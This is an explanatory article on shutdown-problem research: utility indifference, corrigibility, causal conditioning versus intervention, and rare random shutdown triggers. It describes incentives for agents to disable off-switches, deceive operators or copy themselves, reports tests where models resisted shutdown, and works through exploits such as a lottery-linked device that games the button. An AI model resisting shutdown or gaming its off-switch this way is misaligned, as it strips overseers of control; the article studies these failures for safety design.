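# Intervening on versus conditioning on a random shutdown trigger in an agent's world model

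## What is a random shutdown trigger, and what are the two ways to suppose that it fired?

A random shutdown trigger is a chance event that engineers connect to an AI system's off-switch, so that the system shuts down if the event comes out one way and keeps running otherwise. The standard example is a quantum measurement with two possible results. The trigger may fire so rarely that nobody ever sees it happen. Its main use is in planning. Some designs have an AI agent choose its actions as if the trigger had fired, in the hope that this will make the agent accept shutdown and leave the switch alone.

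Such an agent needs a world model, which is a probabilistic model of how the world works and responds to the agent's actions. It also needs a rule for supposing, within that model, that an event has occurred. It can condition on the event, which means working out what the world is probably like given that the event occurred. Or it can intervene, which means making the event occur in the model while leaving its causes unchanged. The two rules can give very different answers in the same model. The literature on choosing between them is mostly theoretical and grew out of an older puzzle about off-switches.

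### The shutdown problem

An agent will do worse at almost any goal once it is switched off. If the agent's world model includes this fact, and the agent has the means, it has a reason to disable the switch, deceive the people near it or copy itself elsewhere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

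Removing an agent's incentive to prevent the press of its shutdown button can give it an incentive to cause the press, and vice versa. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) showed this for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numerical scores they assign to outcomes. The obvious remedy is to give the agent a fixed amount of utility, c, for shutting down after a press. If c is too low, the agent still gains by preventing the press, and if c is too high, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing harm until its operators press the button.

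Some invented numbers show how narrow the safe range can be. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility from normal work if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is one half. For 2 units of effort it can mislead its operators and cut that chance to one tenth. For the same 2 units it can provoke them and raise the chance to nine tenths. Honest work is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c. Misleading the operators is worth 0.9 × 98 + 0.1c, which is the larger sum whenever c is below 95.5. Provoking them is worth 0.1 × 98 + 0.9c, which wins whenever c is above 100.5. The agent leaves the button alone only between those two figures, and as manipulation gets cheaper the range closes in on 100, the value of carrying on undisturbed. (*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes a different route and defends agents that aim at their own shutdown, on the ground that the incentive to manipulate people into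 it is a less serious problem than it looks.)

Researchers disagree about how far real systems behave like this. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, so we can't tell what it will do just from the fact that survival is useful for one of them. He also reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that the next request for a problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. A DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. The theorems of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proved similar results for a wider class of agents, but he too assumes some consistency,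 for instance that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Such proofs apply to a real system only as far as it meets their conditions.

### Armstrong's construction

The right compensation in the example above was 100 only because the example stipulated what carrying on was worth. Real programmers would not know this value, and it would change as the agent's prospects changed. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed that the utility function should calculate the compensation itself. *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, describes his report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem and says that it was unsuccessful.

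Armstrong imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would target the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off, without anyone having to understand what the AI's utility function rewards.

The construction goes as follows. Let u be the AI's original utility function, and let X be a chance event that comes out 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Sort the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, putting two worlds in the same group if their histories are identical up to the moment of X. Each group E splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E₁) for the utility the AI would expect if it were certain to end up in E₁, and U(E₀) for the same quantity in E₀. The new utility function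 v gives every world its old value, except that for worlds in E₁

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The subtraction cancels, on average, the utility the AI expected from X = 1, and the addition replaces it with the utility the AI would have expected from X = 0. Both halves of every group now have the same expected utility, U(E₀).

Suppose a single history has two possible continuations (the numbers are again invented). Someone has pressed the detonator, and X determines whether it works. If X = 1, the explosives go off and the AI ends with the 20 units it already had. If X = 0, the detonator fails and the AI goes on to collect 100. The probability p that X = 1 is 0.99. Under u, the AI expects 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8 units. Disarming the explosives beforehand would use up 5 units and leave it with 95, so it disarms them. Under v, the world with the explosion scores 20 − 20 + 100 = 100. The AI now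 expects 100 whatever the value of p, and disarming would still leave it with only 95, so it doesn't disarm the explosives.

When E₁ contains more than one world, their scores all shift by the same amount, so the AI still prefers the better ones. For example, an explosion that left 10 or 30 units with equal chance would produce scores of 90 and 110, which average 100. Grouping worlds by history also preserves the AI's interest in everything that happens before X. If earlier work had raised the value of survival from 100 to 140, both halves of that history's group would be worth 140, so the AI would still have its reason to do the work.

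Armstrong proved that, up to the moment of X, the AI makes the same decisions for every value of p. In the online discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter restated this as the AI acting as if it were certain that the measurement will come out 0, and Armstrong agreed. The commenter then objected that such an AI would still avoid alarming the guard, who might have other means of stopping it, and would keep looking cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong conceded most of this and claimed only that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people time.

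The same commenter asked why anyone should change the utilities, when setting the probability of all the X = 1 worlds to zero would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong preferred to leave the AI's beliefs alone. An AI with the altered probabilities would hold a false belief and might work out that people had planted it. If X then came out 1, the AI would know that an event it considered impossible had happened.

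*AI indifference through utility manipulation* explains that X = 1 was nearly certain in the explosives story, yet the AI planned for the rare case in which the detonator failed. The paper also mentions a similar use for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle sends each answer through a quantum process that has a minute chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. If X = 0 stands for erasure, the formula yields an oracle that picks its answers as though nobody would read them, although somebody almost always does. A random shutdown trigger applies the same pattern to the off-switch, so the agent plans for the rare case in which it is shut down, even though it almost always keeps running.

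Armstrong allowed X to be any uncertain event, even the future level of the stock market, but he recommended a quantum measurement for two reasons. First, its probability stays fixed, whereas the probability of an event that is uncertain only because the AI is ignorant of something changes as the AI learns more. Second, a quantum measurement keeps both results possible until it happens, which prevents a division by zero. U(E₀) is the average utility of the worlds in E₀, calculated by summing their utilities, weighted by probability, and dividing by the probability of E₀. If the AI discovers ahead of time that X is bound to come out 1, E₀ has probability zero and the compensation term becomes zero divided by zero. What the AI does next then depends on how its programmers handled the error, which is a poor basis for a safety measure. He thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also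 work.

The mathematics also relies on X being independent of everything that came before it. This lets the AI group histories that it can't yet tell apart, compute one compensation for the whole group, and refine that figure later without invalidating its earlier calculations. Independence is plausible if a quantum measurement determines X, but not if a person does by pressing a button, because people press shutdown buttons for reasons that are likely to include the AI's own conduct.

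Soares and colleagues applied the technique to exactly such a button. Write U_N for the agent's normal utility function and U_S for one that rewards shutting down. After an action a, their agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for expected utility, and the vertical bar means "given". The two terms play the same role as U(E₀) and U(E₁), but they now compare worlds with and without a press, and a press has causes. Soares and colleagues proved that, until it learns whether the button is pressed, this agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. The belief comes from conditioning, which an agent can exploit by arranging for the button to be pressed if it has bad luck. They compared the fault to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by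 what it is evidence for, and suggested that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix it. They left the details to future work.

### Conditioning and intervention

The usual tool for separating the two kinds of reasoning is the causal graph, a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows run from causes to their effects. An arrow from one variable to another, as *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) puts the convention, marks the first as a direct cause of the second. The graph of a random shutdown trigger, in its simplest form, is a chain:

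R → T → S

R is the random source, the physical chance event itself. T is the trigger record, the signal or reading that says the trigger has fired, whatever caused it. S is the shutdown. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows say that the source affects the shutdown only by way of the record, so the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

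P(r, t, s) = P(r) × P(t | r) × P(s | t)

A barometer shows what a causal arrow adds to a correlation. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so a low reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle down by hand does not cause one. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019) takes this example from the philosopher James Woodward. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure is low on 10% of days, that the needle drops on 90% of those days and 5% of the others, and that storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest. Somebody who sees a low needle should put the chance of low pressure at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds, and the chance of a storm at about 42%. Pushing the needle down gives no information about the weather, so somebody who does that should leave the chance of a storm at 10.5%, the average for all days.

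Barometer readings and weather reports alone can't establish this difference, however many we collect. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) points out that we can't use a model of weather and barometer to work out whether moving the needle by hand would affect the weather unless the model includes the direction of the causal relation. An agent that uses both operations therefore needs a world model with arrows showing the direction of causation.

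Conditioning is what the observer of the needle does. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes it as two steps: eliminate the probability of every world that is incompatible with the observation, then scale up what remains until it sums to one. Applied to the trigger record, this is Bayes' rule:

P(r | T = 1) = P(T = 1 | r) × P(r) / P(T = 1)

Conditioning on an effect changes the probabilities of its possible causes. For example, conditioning on a record that the trigger fired raises the probability of whatever tends to produce such a record.

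Intervention is what the hand on the needle does. Judea Pearl's notation for it is do(T = 1), and it means that something from outside the model sets T to 1, so that T no longer depends on its usual causes. The arrows into T disappear and the arrows out of it remain. The matching formula is the truncated factorisation, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states for any causal graph: take the ordinary product, strike out the factor of each variable that the intervention sets, and give probability zero to any world where such a variable has some other value. For the chain, this leaves

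P(r, s | do(T = 1)) = P(r) × P(s | T = 1)

The factor P(t | r) has gone, and with it the only link through which a change in T could alter beliefs about R.

In this example, the random source fires with probability 0.001, the record always matches the source, and the agent shuts down in 98% of the cases where the record reads "fired" and never otherwise. These figures are also invented. The table gives the probability of each possible world before any supposition, after conditioning, and after intervention.

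| R (source fires) | T (record says "fired") | S (shutdown) | No supposition | Given T = 1 | do(T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97902 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00098 | 0.98 | 0.00098 |

The chance of shutdown is 98% under both operations, because shutdown lies downstream of the record. After conditioning, the agent is certain that the source fired. After intervention, it still gives that a probability of one in a thousand, and it assigns nearly all its probability to worlds where the record reads "fired" but the source did nothing. An intervention can therefore shift the agent's belief to worlds that, like these, had no probability in its original model.

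The agent could also intervene on R. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) remarks that setting a variable with no causes in the model works like any other intervention, giving the chosen value probability 1. Conditioning on such a variable gives the same result, since it has no causes to revise beliefs about. The choice of operation matters when the agent instead supposes something about the record, or about a button, which various things might have set.

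Some designs for a shutdown button oblige the agent to make exactly that supposition. Arbital describes a scheme that scores each action by fixed weights, for instance 0.75 for the case without a press and 0.25 for the case with one. With T as the record of the press, the score of an action a is

0.75 × E[U_N | a, T = 0] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, T = 1]

The weights stay the same whatever the agent does, so it should have no incentive to make a press more or less likely. The score still depends on what the agent believes about the world in each case, and the bars in the formula mean that it works this out by conditioning. In a proposal reported in the same article, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor used do(T = 0) and do(T = 1) there instead, and also required the weight on a press to match its real probability under the chosen action. They meant to cut the button off from its causes, so that the agent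 would have no reason to tie the press to other events.

The agent's plans for the trigger depend on which operation it uses. If it conditions, it prepares for a world in which something caused the record to read "fired". If it intervenes, it prepares for the world as it ordinarily is, but with the record set to "fired" and nothing in its model to explain why.

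## What does an agent infer when it conditions on a trigger that almost never fires?

Suppose three independent events can occur on any given day, and any one of them makes the trigger record T read 1. The random source fires with probability 10⁻⁹, the recording device malfunctions with probability 10⁻⁷, and somebody tampers with the device with probability 10⁻⁶. (All figures in this section's examples are invented.) Two of these events coincide only about once in ten trillion days, so the chance that T reads 1 is almost exactly the sum of the three probabilities, 1.101 × 10⁻⁶. To condition on T = 1, the agent divides the probability of each event by that sum.

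| Cause of the record | Probability beforehand | Probability given T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 10⁻⁶ | 90.8% |
| Malfunction | 10⁻⁷ | 9.1% |
| Random source | 10⁻⁹ | 0.09% |

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every day when T reads 1 by the same factor, about 908,000, so tampering remains a thousand times as likely as a genuine firing. An event that the agent could safely have ignored is now its leading hypothesis. A bizarre explanation, in this sense, is an unlikely cause that becomes the leading hypothesis only because the agent has supposed something even rarer.

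The problem is that the record reads 1 whatever the cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar problem in AI systems that plan with predictive models. We might select actions that lead to good-looking measurements without being able to tell whether the outcome is good or the sensor is corrupted.

### How the inference distorts a plan

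Suppose the agent runs a company's computer network, and every morning it decides how it will give up control if T reads 1. It can hand over quietly, or it can first lock the network down by cancelling every password. A quiet handover is worth 10 if there is no intruder and 2 if there is one. Locking down first is worth 6 either way. The designers want a plan for a genuine random shutdown, which involves no intruder, so they want the quiet handover.

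An agent that conditions on T = 1 values the handover at

0.908 × 2 + 0.092 × 10 ≈ 2.7

and locks everything down. It would do so whenever it put the chance of an intruder above one half. On an ordinary day that chance is one in a million, and the handover is worth 9.99999.

The agent has reasoned correctly about the record. If T ever did read 1, tampering would be the best guess, and a security team would be right to look for an intruder. But the designers introduced the supposition only to make the agent plan for an uneventful shutdown, and they have it plan under that supposition every day, when there is almost never an intruder. If locking down takes preparation, such as cancelling passwords in advance, the operators lose access to their own network on normal days.

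Better equipment can make this worse. Suppose the engineers add a second recording device and let T read 1 only when both devices agree. Two independent malfunctions would coincide with probability 10⁻¹⁴, so malfunction is no longer a plausible explanation. But someone who can tamper with one device can probably tamper with the other, so tampering now accounts for 99.9% of the cases where T reads 1, and the handover is worth only 2.0.

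### The cosmic-ray case

The closest published case concerns an agent's own actions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examined evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges each action by conditioning on taking it. Their example is an agent that is almost certain to take a second-rate action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. When this agent conditions on taking the best action, it infers that cosmic rays have compromised it, in which case it would pay a significant sum to be reset. It may therefore prefer the second-rate action.

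Suppose the best action is worth 10, the second-best is worth 8, and a reset subtracts 5. The agent scores the best action at about 10 − 5 = 5 and takes the second-best one. The mistake sustains itself: because the agent never chooses the best action, cosmic rays remain the only thing that could make it act that way, and its belief about them stays accurate. Soares and Fallenstein blamed "spurious correlations" in the conditional distribution. These correlations concern what could cause the agent to take the action, which has no bearing on what the action would achieve.

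The agent could partly fix this problem by picking actions at random now and then, much more often than cosmic rays strike. Taking the best action would then usually result from a random pick, so it would no longer suggest a damaged processor. Designers of a shutdown trigger can similarly make the random source fire more often.

### How often the trigger would have to fire

Let p be the probability of a genuine firing and q the total probability of all its rivals. Given T = 1, the genuine event has probability p / (p + q), as long as all the causes are rare. For this to reach some target s,

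p ≥ q × s / (1 − s)

A target of 99% requires p to be at least 99 times q. Here q is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so p must be at least about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one day in 9,200. That is more than 100,000 times the rate in the example. A target of 99.9% would require p to be at least about one day in 910.

The right target depends on the decision, because a bizarre explanation needs less probability to determine the agent's plan when it would be worse if true. In the network example, the agent switches to the quiet handover once p passes 9 × 10⁻⁷, even though the random source would then account for only 45% of the cases where T = 1. If handing over to an intruder were worth −990 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ before the agent switched.

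The designers wanted a rare trigger because every genuine firing shuts down a system that was working properly. If the trigger fires with probability 10⁻⁹ a day, a single system would run for an average of 2.7 million years before being shut down this way. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a day, it would run for an average of 25 years, and a company with 10,000 copies would have about one such shutdown a day. Malfunction and tampering together would produce a false record somewhere in the company about once every three months. The 99% target therefore requires the company to accept 99 shutdowns of working systems for every false record. Measuring by the minute instead of the day doesn't change this ratio, since it shrinks p and q alike.

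The alternative is to leave p at 10⁻⁹ and reduce q to about 10⁻¹¹. Engineers would have to make malfunction and tampering, taken together, about 109,000 times less likely than in the example.

*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) suggests taking a random event that the AI can't manipulate, making one outcome almost certain, and defining the counterfactual by the other outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can produce strange beliefs, which sets a lower limit on how improbable the event can safely be. He thought it natural to condition on reasonably likely events instead. He gave no figure for the limit, and there is no general one because, by the formula above, the limit depends on q, which differs from one installation to the next.

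### Probabilities that nobody can check

The engineers can set p, at least roughly, by their choice of random source, but they have to estimate q, and the agent's plan is very sensitive to that estimate. The next table keeps the probability of the random source firing at 10⁻⁹ and of a malfunction at 10⁻⁷, and varies only the probability of tampering.

| Chance of tampering per day | Tampering, given T = 1 | Random source, given T = 1 | Value of handing over | Agent's plan | p needed for 99% |
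|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.0% | 0.01% | 2.1 | Lock down | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 90.8% | 0.09% | 2.7 | Lock down | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 49.8% | 0.50% | 6.02 | Hand over | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.0% | 0.90% | 9.3 | Hand over | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Changing one number from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ reverses the plan. Even in the last two rows, where the agent does what the designers want, it does so for the wrong reason. It assigns less than 1% probability to the random source. It chooses the handover because it considers a malfunction, which involves no intruder, 49.8% likely in one row and 90.1% likely in the other. If a malfunction called for its own precautions, the agent might take those instead.

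Such an error doesn't show in the agent's ordinary behaviour. On a normal day, raising the chance of tampering from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ changes the value of the handover by less than 0.0001, so the agent's estimate could be badly wrong for years without anybody noticing.

Testing is also a impractical way to establish rates this low. To be 95% confident that a device malfunctions on fewer than one day in ten million, engineers would need about 30 million device-days without a malfunction. They can't run such a trial for tampering, because the rate depends on who wants to interfere and what those people learn. They therefore have to rely on judgement, but according to the blog Slate Star Codex, people are badly overconfident even about trivia questions, so a stated chance of one in a million deserves suspicion.

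The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores a related problem in AI models, which is how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes it. A talk called *Low probability estimation* describes the theoretical results so far as early. Such methods might eventually help estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, but not how likely a stranger is to tamper with a recording device.

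The list of causes may also be incomplete. Christiano mentioned sceptical hypotheses, on which the world is very different from how it appears. For instance, the agent might assign a probability of 10⁻⁴ to its whole situation being a test in which the examiners always set T to 1. Conditioning on T = 1 would raise that probability to 98.9%, and the agent would plan to please the examiners. The random source would have to fire on one day in a hundred for the genuine event to have a probability of 99% once this hypothesis is included.

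### Rare events in other designs

The same arithmetic applies to other proposals that rely on rare events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle meant to have no incentive to manipulate the people who read its answers. As in Armstrong's earlier design, a rare erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It can get a reward only if an erasure happens, so it does best by reporting what it expects given an erasure.

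One test of the idea used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts partly fulfilled themselves. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. The design should produce this result, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast. The simulation had no malfunctions or intruders, so it couldn't show what an oracle does when an erasure has several possible causes.

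Suppose a company will normally make a profit of 20 million. A regional power failure, which has probability 10⁻⁶, would cut that to 5 million and make the system record an erasure. If genuine erasures happen with probability 10⁻⁹, the oracle's best forecast is about 5 million, and its readers see that forecast even when the power is on. If genuine erasures happen 1% of the time, the forecast is almost exactly 20 million.

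According to *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events*, an essay about agents with impossible beliefs, such an oracle may change its beliefs about later events when it supposes that nobody reads its message, but its beliefs about earlier events should stay nearly the same. The agent with the trigger record fails this condition, since its belief in tampering rises from one in a million to nine in ten.

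Oracle designers face the same pull in both directions as the designers of a shutdown trigger. Each erasure costs them an answer, which is a reason to make erasures rare, but the oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke also learns only from erasures. Collecting 500 of them takes about 50,000 questions at a rate of 1% and 500 billion at a rate of 10⁻⁹. (*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids the loss of answers with an oracle whose erasures happen only in the world model it plans with.)

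*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes consulting a person on each of a machine's decisions with only a small probability, because human time is expensive and replies are slow. Otherwise, the machine does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. If the machine's operator also consults people when something looks wrong, and these emergencies are more common than random consultations, then most consultations happen in emergencies. The machine will therefore predict what a person would say in an emergency and do that all the time.

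People who witness a rare event also draw conclusions from it, and the agent has to predict what they will do. *Humans get different counterfactuals* considers an "on" signal to an AI that a random barrier blocks with some tiny probability ε. People who saw the signal blocked might decide that all their models of the world were wrong and behave erratically, or they might just switch the AI on again. The proposed remedy is to put a second random barrier in front of the first. The second barrier blocks the signal 1% of the time, and people can't tell which barrier was responsible. They would then attribute a blocked signal to the common barrier with probability about 1 − 100ε. If ε is 10⁻⁹, they would be wrong about once in ten million such cases. They would also have planned their response, since people prepare for things that happen one time in a hundred. The remedy makes human behaviour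 more sensible in the world that the AI plans for, but the AI still conditions on the rare event and can reach bizarre explanations of its own.

### Probability zero

If the agent assigns zero probability to T = 1, conditioning on it requires dividing by zero, which Armstrong used a quantum measurement to avoid. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment can face the same problem. An accurate enough description of the environment gives probability zero to every action the agent won't take, so the agent can't evaluate those actions by conditioning. Making the agent uncertain about its own behaviour partly fixes this, but they found that unsatisfactory, and their cosmic-ray case shows that conditioning on an event with a tiny positive probability also causes a problem.

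Letting the probabilities shrink towards zero doesn't give the agent a sensible value either, because the result depends on how fast each one shrinks. If the probabilities of all three causes in the trigger example shrink in proportion, the inferred probability of tampering stays at 90.8%. The inferred probability of a genuine event approaches 1 if the probabilities of the two rival causes shrink faster than that of the random source, and 0 if they shrink more slowly.

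If designers gave tampering and malfunction zero prior probability, the agent would be certain, given T = 1, that the random source had fired, even if the chance of that was only 10⁻⁹. But the agent could then never come to believe in tampering, because Bayes' rule updates by multiplying the prior, which is zero. Christiano also warned that giving an AI a very confident model of the world, in order to eliminate sceptical hypotheses, can quickly have strange results.

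*JFK was not assassinated* describes how an agent might reason if it gave probability zero to the assassination of President Kennedy. At first the agent decides that the films are fake and the body is a double's. As every attempt to expose the conspiracy fails, it comes to expect more evidence of an assassination, because such thorough conspirators would keep producing it. Eventually it may settle on a miracle, in which Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes, and by then its predictions are almost the same as those of someone who believes the assassination happened.

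Ruling out tampering and malfunction could have a similar effect on the agent with the trigger. A cause the designers never listed, such as a bug in the software that reads the device, might have a probability of 10⁻⁸, ten times that of the random source. Given T = 1, the agent would then assign 91% probability to the bug. The designers would have to think of every cause more likely than one in a billion and rule each of them out.

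## What can an agent gain by conditioning on an event it can influence?

An agent that conditions on a rare trigger makes bad plans even if it never touches the trigger. If it can also influence the event it conditions on, it has something to gain, because it can arrange for the event to coincide with good luck. It will then plan as though the luck were certain. The shutdown button of Soares and colleagues has this flaw. (The figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named for them.)

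### The infinite improbability drive

Their agent receives U_N without a press, and U_S plus the compensation f(a) after one. The expected utility of an action a is therefore

P(no press; a) × E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press; a) × (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a))

The compensation cancels E[U_S | press; a] in the last bracket and puts E[U_N | no press; a] in its place. Both cases now have the same value, and their probabilities add up to one, so the whole sum is

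E[U_N | no press; a]

The probability of a press no longer appears in the agent's calculation, as the designers wanted. But the agent's action still determines what the world is like when nobody presses the button. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, described how an agent could exploit this. The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, so if there is no press, the ticket must have won.

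Suppose an ordinary day's work is worth 100 units. The ticket and the device cost 1 unit each, and the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10,000. The prize is worth only 0.01 units on average, so the plan wastes almost 2 units. But the agent considers only the worlds where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the ticket wins. It therefore values the plan at 100 − 2 + 10,000 = 10,098 and carries it out. On 999,999 days in a million, the ticket loses and the device shuts the agent down. The agent is indifferent to this because the compensation term credits it with 10,098 on those days too.

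Eliezer Yudkowsky called this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent behaves as if it could make any unlikely event happen, as long as something presses the button whenever the event doesn't happen.

The device doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If it fails to press the button on one losing day in a thousand, the chance of a win given no press is only about 0.1%, but that still adds 10 units to the plan's value, for a total of 108. The agent would give up the plan only if the device failed on more than about one losing day in 200.

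The agent could also do this without a lottery or a device, by frightening its user into pressing the button after every setback. Conditioning on no press would then make setbacks look impossible, and the agent would take risks that it should avoid.

The agent already reasons causally about its own actions, so requiring it to do so can't fix this. In Fallenstein's model, the probabilities that follow an action are meant to be the ones the action would cause. The mistake comes from then conditioning on the button. If the agent supposed do(no press) instead, the ticket would keep its one-in-a-million chance, the plan would be worth 98.01, and the agent would go to work.

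### Why the lottery plan fails against Armstrong's version

The lottery plan predates *Corrigibility*: in 2010, a commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raised it as an objection to Armstrong's construction. The commenter imagined being indifferent to dying, buying a lottery ticket, and committing to die if it lost. The ticket had a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of gaining 99, so its expected value was zero. But anyone who survives this plan has gained 99, and indifference would seem to give dying the same score.

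One reply was that dying after a loss scores the same as surviving it, so the agent gains nothing. The commenter answered that a commitment made before the draw would avoid this problem, and gave a more exact version. The agent builds a helper and tells it to enter a lottery at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the helper tries to kill the agent. If the ticket wins, the helper pays the winnings into the agent's account at 1 a.m. The agent stops observing the world until midnight, when it learns whether anybody tried to kill it. Until then it can't tell a win from a loss, so the commenter put both in the same group of histories. Most worlds in that group without an attack contain a winning ticket, so the agent's compensation would be the value of a win.

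Armstrong replied that his formula makes the AI indifferent to X, a specific quantum event inside the detonator, rather than to death in general. The helper can set off the detonator, but by then the ticket has already lost, whether X is 1 or 0. The formula groups worlds by their actual history, whether or not the AI has observed it, so it never groups a world where the ticket lost with one where the ticket won.

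With the commenter's figures, an AI that loses scores −1 whether it is blown up or survives because the detonator failed. If the ticket wins, the helper leaves the detonator alone, X never happens, and the world gets its ordinary score of 99. The plan is therefore worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing. The commenter accepted this and blamed the confusion partly on a definition based on what the AI could observe, but mostly on not having read the informal part of the proposal carefully.

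Armstrong thought that only two things could break the indifference: a technology for manipulating the probabilities of quantum events, or somebody offering to reward the AI for giving up its indifference. His defence depends on X being an event that the AI can't influence. Soares and colleagues replace X with the button press itself, which an agent can influence in many ways.

### Adding a random event to the button

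Fallenstein then examined a version closer to Armstrong's. Somebody can press the button, but the signal also has to get past a random event that very occasionally blocks it. The agent switches to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. Its compensation in that case is based on the worlds where somebody pressed the button and the random event blocked the signal. The same cancellation as before gives

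P(no press; a) × E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press; a) × E[U_N | press, blocked; a]

The formula again includes the probability of a press, so an agent that makes good outcomes rare must give them little weight. Under the lottery plan, the device presses the button unless the ticket wins. A win contributes 0.000001 × 10,098. If a blocked signal is equally likely whether the ticket won or lost, the agent should expect that the ticket lost when a signal is blocked, and the cases with a press contribute 0.999999 × 98. The total is 98.01, so the agent goes to work.

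Fallenstein assumed that the random event was independent of everything else and that the agent couldn't influence it. Under those conditions she could find no improbability drive, but she had no proof that none exists. (She did find a different fault, which is that the agent would accept bad bets on the random event.)

The agent can use the exploit again if it can influence whether the signal is blocked. It ensures that the button is pressed and builds a device that blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. The only worlds with a press and a blocked signal are then worlds where the ticket won, so the agent again values the plan at 10,098, even though the signal will almost certainly get through and shut the agent down.

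### Fixing the probability of a press

Another approach is to keep changes in the probability of a press from affecting the agent's score. The Arbital scheme does this by giving the case with a press a fixed weight, q, and the case without one a weight of 1 − q. Armstrong called this the "evidential" counterfactual. He objected that the agent will try to make one case much better while making it less likely, because the improvement raises the score and the drop in probability doesn't lower it.

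The lottery plan does this to the case without a press. Suppose q is one half and a shutdown is worth 10 units. Ordinary work scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, while the lottery plan scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10,098 = 5,054. A higher q would reduce the advantage, but the lottery plan would still score higher for any q below one.

The agent can also use ordinary variation in its circumstances. In a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an AI makes paperclips unless a button switches it to making staples. It first receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with every number equally likely, and can then press the button itself before it starts production. The objective gives a weight of one half to the number of staples expected given a press and one half to the number of paperclips expected given no press. If each unit of resources makes one object, the AI's score depends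 on when it presses the button:

| When the AI presses the button | Staples, given a press | Paperclips, given no press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, whatever it has | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With 6 or more units | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| With 9 or 10 units | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Only with 10 units | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The AI makes 5.5 objects on average in every row. It gets the best score by pressing the button only when it has 10 objects, because this gives half the total weight to an outcome that happens a tenth of the time. The commenter compared the tactic to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral districts to win more seats with the same votes.

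Donald Hobson suggested a weight of one half to solve a different problem. An AI that is certain nobody will press its button has no reason to repair a broken circuit breaker that the button needs to work. If it gives a press even odds, it will repair the breaker, and it will accept a small loss to find out whether somebody has pressed the button. Hobson accepted some clumsiness in return. His AI would ignore a human hand moving towards the button and wouldn't take care to avoid stepping on a button left on the floor.

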